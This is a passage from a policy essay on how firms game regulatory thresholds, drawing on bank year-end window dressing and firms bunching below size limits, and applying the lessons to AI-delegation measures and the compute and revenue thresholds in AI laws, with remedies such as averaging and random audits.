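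The economist Robert Lucas made a broader point in 1976, now called the Lucas critique. A statistical model describes how people behaved under past policies. People take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy changes the relations in the model. The old relations are then a poor guide to the new policy's effects, even if nobody is trying to deceive the regulator.

Suppose that before the law set a limit of 60 per cent, firms below that level usually coped well when their AI systems failed, while firms above it did not. A firm at 70 per cent can now get under the limit by giving some decisions back to its staff, by passing them to a contractor whose use of AI does not count towards the firm's figure, or by falsely reporting 59 per cent. The regulator sees much the same number in each case, but only giving decisions back to staff makes the firm better at coping with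 a failure.

### A steady figure from an unsteady firm

A firm that steers its reported figure towards a target also distorts the early-warning statistics. In the table, the firm sends just enough decisions to a contractor each quarter to report about 58 per cent, and it never misses that target by more than one percentage point.

| | Twelve quarters, per cent of decisions | Variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
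|---|---|---|---|
| True share made by AI | 64, 66, 68, 71, 73, 73, 72, 69, 67, 65, 64, 64 | 11.5 | 0.74 |
| Share moved to the contractor | 6, 7, 9, 14, 16, 14, 14, 12, 9, 6, 6, 7 | 13.0 | 0.72 |
| Reported share | 58, 59, 59, 57, 57, 59, 58, 57, 58, 59, 58, 57 | 0.7 | 0.00 |

The slow swings have moved to the contractor's books, so the reported share makes the firm appear to recover from every disturbance within a quarter. If the firm's true recovery slowed further, the reported share would not reveal this until the contractor ran out of room. With room for only 12 per cent of decisions, for example, the reported share would be 59 in the fourth quarter and 61 in the fifth. Unlike the industry in the earlier example, where a professional body pushed adoption back, the firm does not actually recover faster.

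Steering can also make a figure less smooth. If a firm adjusts its figure only for an annual report, the figure dips every December. This can raise the variance, and it makes each quarter resemble the same quarter a year earlier more than the previous quarter.

### Banks in December

Since 2016 the world's most important banks have had to hold extra capital based on a score of how much their failure would harm the financial system. The score traditionally used year-end figures. A bank that moves up a score band must hold additional capital equal to 0.5–1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, or $5–10 billion for a bank with $1 trillion of such assets.

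*How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2020) compared the eight American banks subject to these surcharges with 20 other large banks. In the fourth quarter, the face value of privately traded derivatives fell by 13.4 per cent at the eight banks relative to the others. Banks can lower this figure without changing their exposure to market movements by replacing contracts that offset one another with a single smaller contract.

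The most thorough test, Naylor, Corrias and Welz's *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, covers 70 banks in 16 jurisdictions from 2010 to 2022. It compares banks just below a band's upper limit with banks above a limit or far from one. The two groups behaved alike before the surcharges, but afterwards those just below a limit cut their derivatives more at year-end. Naylor and colleagues attribute about €30 trillion of the nearly €70 trillion year-end drop to the rule. Because each bank's score depends on its share of worldwide activity, one bank's temporary cut can also raise other banks' scores.

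In reply to regulators, three industry groups (GFMA, IIF and ISDA) said the evidence of such behaviour was not robust. Trading is seasonal, as the ECB (2023) acknowledges, which may explain part of the drop that Naylor and colleagues do not attribute to the rule. But an ordinary December lull should not start affecting banks near a limit more than others just when the surcharge begins. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2022) also found larger year-end reductions at banks that had more to gain and could adjust their balance sheets more easily.

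### Firms just below a size limit

When many organisations face the same limit, researchers can look for a different pattern, called bunching, in which too many firms lie just below the limit and too few just above it. They count the firms of each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts far from the limit, and compare the counts near the limit with that curve. If the curve predicts 100 firms with 49 employees, just below the limit, and the records show 150, about 50 firms have probably held down either their staff or the number they report.

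In France, many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, and firms bunch just below that number. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, estimated that these laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. But Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier found in 2010 that the bunching was much weaker in payroll records than in the headcounts firms gave on tax forms. So some firms may have changed only the number on the form, though the two sources also count employees somewhat differently.

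Revenue thresholds have a similar effect. In Spain, the tax authority monitors firms more closely if their revenue is above €6 million, and Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) found in *Under the Radar* that firms bunch below that figure.

### The thresholds in AI law

California, New York and Illinois use practically the same definitions, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Their laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year face heavier duties. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. The Act has no revenue threshold for the duties that apply to systemic-risk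 models.

| Possible way to stay under a threshold | What the rules already count | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Train in several stages | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the first training run | Some work on another company's model, in the EU |
| Train a small model on a larger one's answers | In the EU, computing used to generate training data | The American definitions do not mention that computing |
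| Use less computing in training and more when the model answers | Nothing | All the computing used to answer |
| Split the company | Revenue of affiliates | Revenue kept by an independent partner that sells the model |
| Sell through a reseller | In the EU, registered business users can help to justify a designation | The reseller's own customers, if it counts as one user |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look. The New York State Senate (2026) text covers anyone who has trained a model above the threshold, so a developer cannot avoid coverage by training a large model and releasing only a small copy. The copy could still fall outside the reporting duties that apply to each large model. The European gap for modified models may be wider. Under Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies another's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than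 a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could usually add almost 3 × 10²⁵ without taking on those duties, nearly three times the amount that would trigger the rule for a new model.

A revenue limit also leaves out companies that spend heavily but sell little. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original law instead covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A well-funded start-up with no sales would have had the full duties under that version, but now has only the lighter ones without needing to game the limit.

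The evidence of gaming comes from banks and from employment and tax rules. Developers have a clear incentive to game these AI thresholds, but there is no comparable evidence that they do. The incentive also seems weak so far, because the heavier duties mostly require publishing a safety plan, following it and reporting on risks. A company with $500 million in revenue would probably not build a worse model to avoid those duties, but it might if the law required government approval before release. Developers also have commercial reasons to use more computing when a model answers, so a shift toward this would not be evidence of avoidance.

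Bunching would be hard to detect because there are so few large models. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then, researchers could check whether suspiciously many models fall just short of the threshold, if developers disclose how much computing they used.

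None of these thresholds measures delegation. A law firm can hand over all its contract review to a model trained with far less than 10²⁵ operations. A rule about delegation would need a different indicator, such as the share of decisions that people still make.

### When a human signature is enough

The easiest version to collect is the share of decisions that a person has approved, but it is also easy to keep high without keeping people in charge. Suppose an insurer has five employees who each spend eight hours a day approving claims decisions drafted by AI. They have 2.4 minutes for each claim if there are 1,000 a day and 29 seconds if there are 5,000, but the insurer can report 100 per cent human approval in both cases.

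New York City, for example, requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but only if the tools replace human judgement or substantially assist it. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The law gives employers a lot of discretion to decide whether it applies to them, so some may have reasoned that it didn't because a recruiter still makes the decision. Others may not have used such tools at all, and the published record does not show which employers used them.

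A regulator could ask how many wrong decisions reviewers catch when a few are inserted at random. This would be better than asking how often they change the AI's decision, because a low figure might mean that the AI is good, and a required minimum would encourage pointless changes. The insurer would need a way to stop the missed errors before they reached customers, and reviewers might learn to recognise the inserted ones.

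Another test is to switch off the AI for a day without notice. This would delay some claims, but it would directly measure how much work the staff can still do without it. An insurer could prepare by keeping skilled staff, which is what the regulator wants.

### What the remedies cost

Banking regulators' main remedy is to use averages instead of year-end snapshots. If a bank holds 100 units of derivatives for eleven months and 70 in December, a year-end snapshot shows 70 but a monthly average shows 97.5. To bring the average down to 70, the bank would have to hold less for most of the year. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) called the year-end adjustments "unacceptable", and the Basel Committee (2026) published final measures against them in October. The US Federal Reserve proposed in March to average daily or monthly values. By December 1 it was preparing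 to finalise its new surcharge rule, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

Averages are less suitable for early warnings. If delegation doubled from 30 to 60 per cent in December, the yearly average would rise only to 32.5. A moving average also has a high autocorrelation even if the original figures have none. A regulator could use the average to decide which duties apply and the original figures to look for slowing down.

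Using several measures helps less if they are combined into a single score. Berry and colleagues examined 13 indicators at American banks and found a significant year-end drop only in derivatives, which suggests that banks adjusted whatever was cheapest to adjust. Measures are more useful when they check one another. For example, rising AI bills and a shrinking payroll would cast doubt on a firm's report that it delegates little. But more measures mean more paperwork and more false alarms. If each of five independent measures gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, at least one will do so 23 per cent of the time.

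Audits on random dates make temporary adjustments expensive. If keeping its figure down costs a firm $1,000 a day, the firm spends $1,000 to prepare for an audit on a known date, but $365,000 to be ready for an unannounced one on any day of the year. However, a single visit may fall on an unusual day, and several visits cost the regulator more and disrupt the firm's work.

The auditor also has to be honest. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the limit when it was above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. From 2028,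 the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids large AI developers from tying an auditor's pay to the results, but still lets them choose the auditor.

Graded duties reduce the reward for staying just below a limit. Under one of the two American scoring methods, each band adds 0.5 percentage points to a bank's surcharge. The Federal Reserve's proposal would reduce these steps to 0.1 points, according to Jones Day's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* (2026). A bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets would then need $1 billion of extra capital when it crossed a step, instead of $5 billion. But more banks would be near a step, so more would have a small incentive to adjust their figures. In AI law, a similar scheme could require an audit every three years above $100 million in revenue and every year above $500 million,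 though this would burden smaller companies.

Firms have little incentive to game an indicator that cannot lead to a penalty. The US Census Bureau may not give regulators an individual firm's answers, so a firm has little to gain by understating its use of AI. But a regulator who sees only the industry total cannot tell which firms to inspect. New York's rules for AI incidents keep developers' reports from the public, but the office that receives them must consider passing them to the attorney general. A developer that is unsure whether an event counts as an incident may therefore hesitate to report it. In American aviation, by contrast, pilots can report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while a separate agency enforces the rules.
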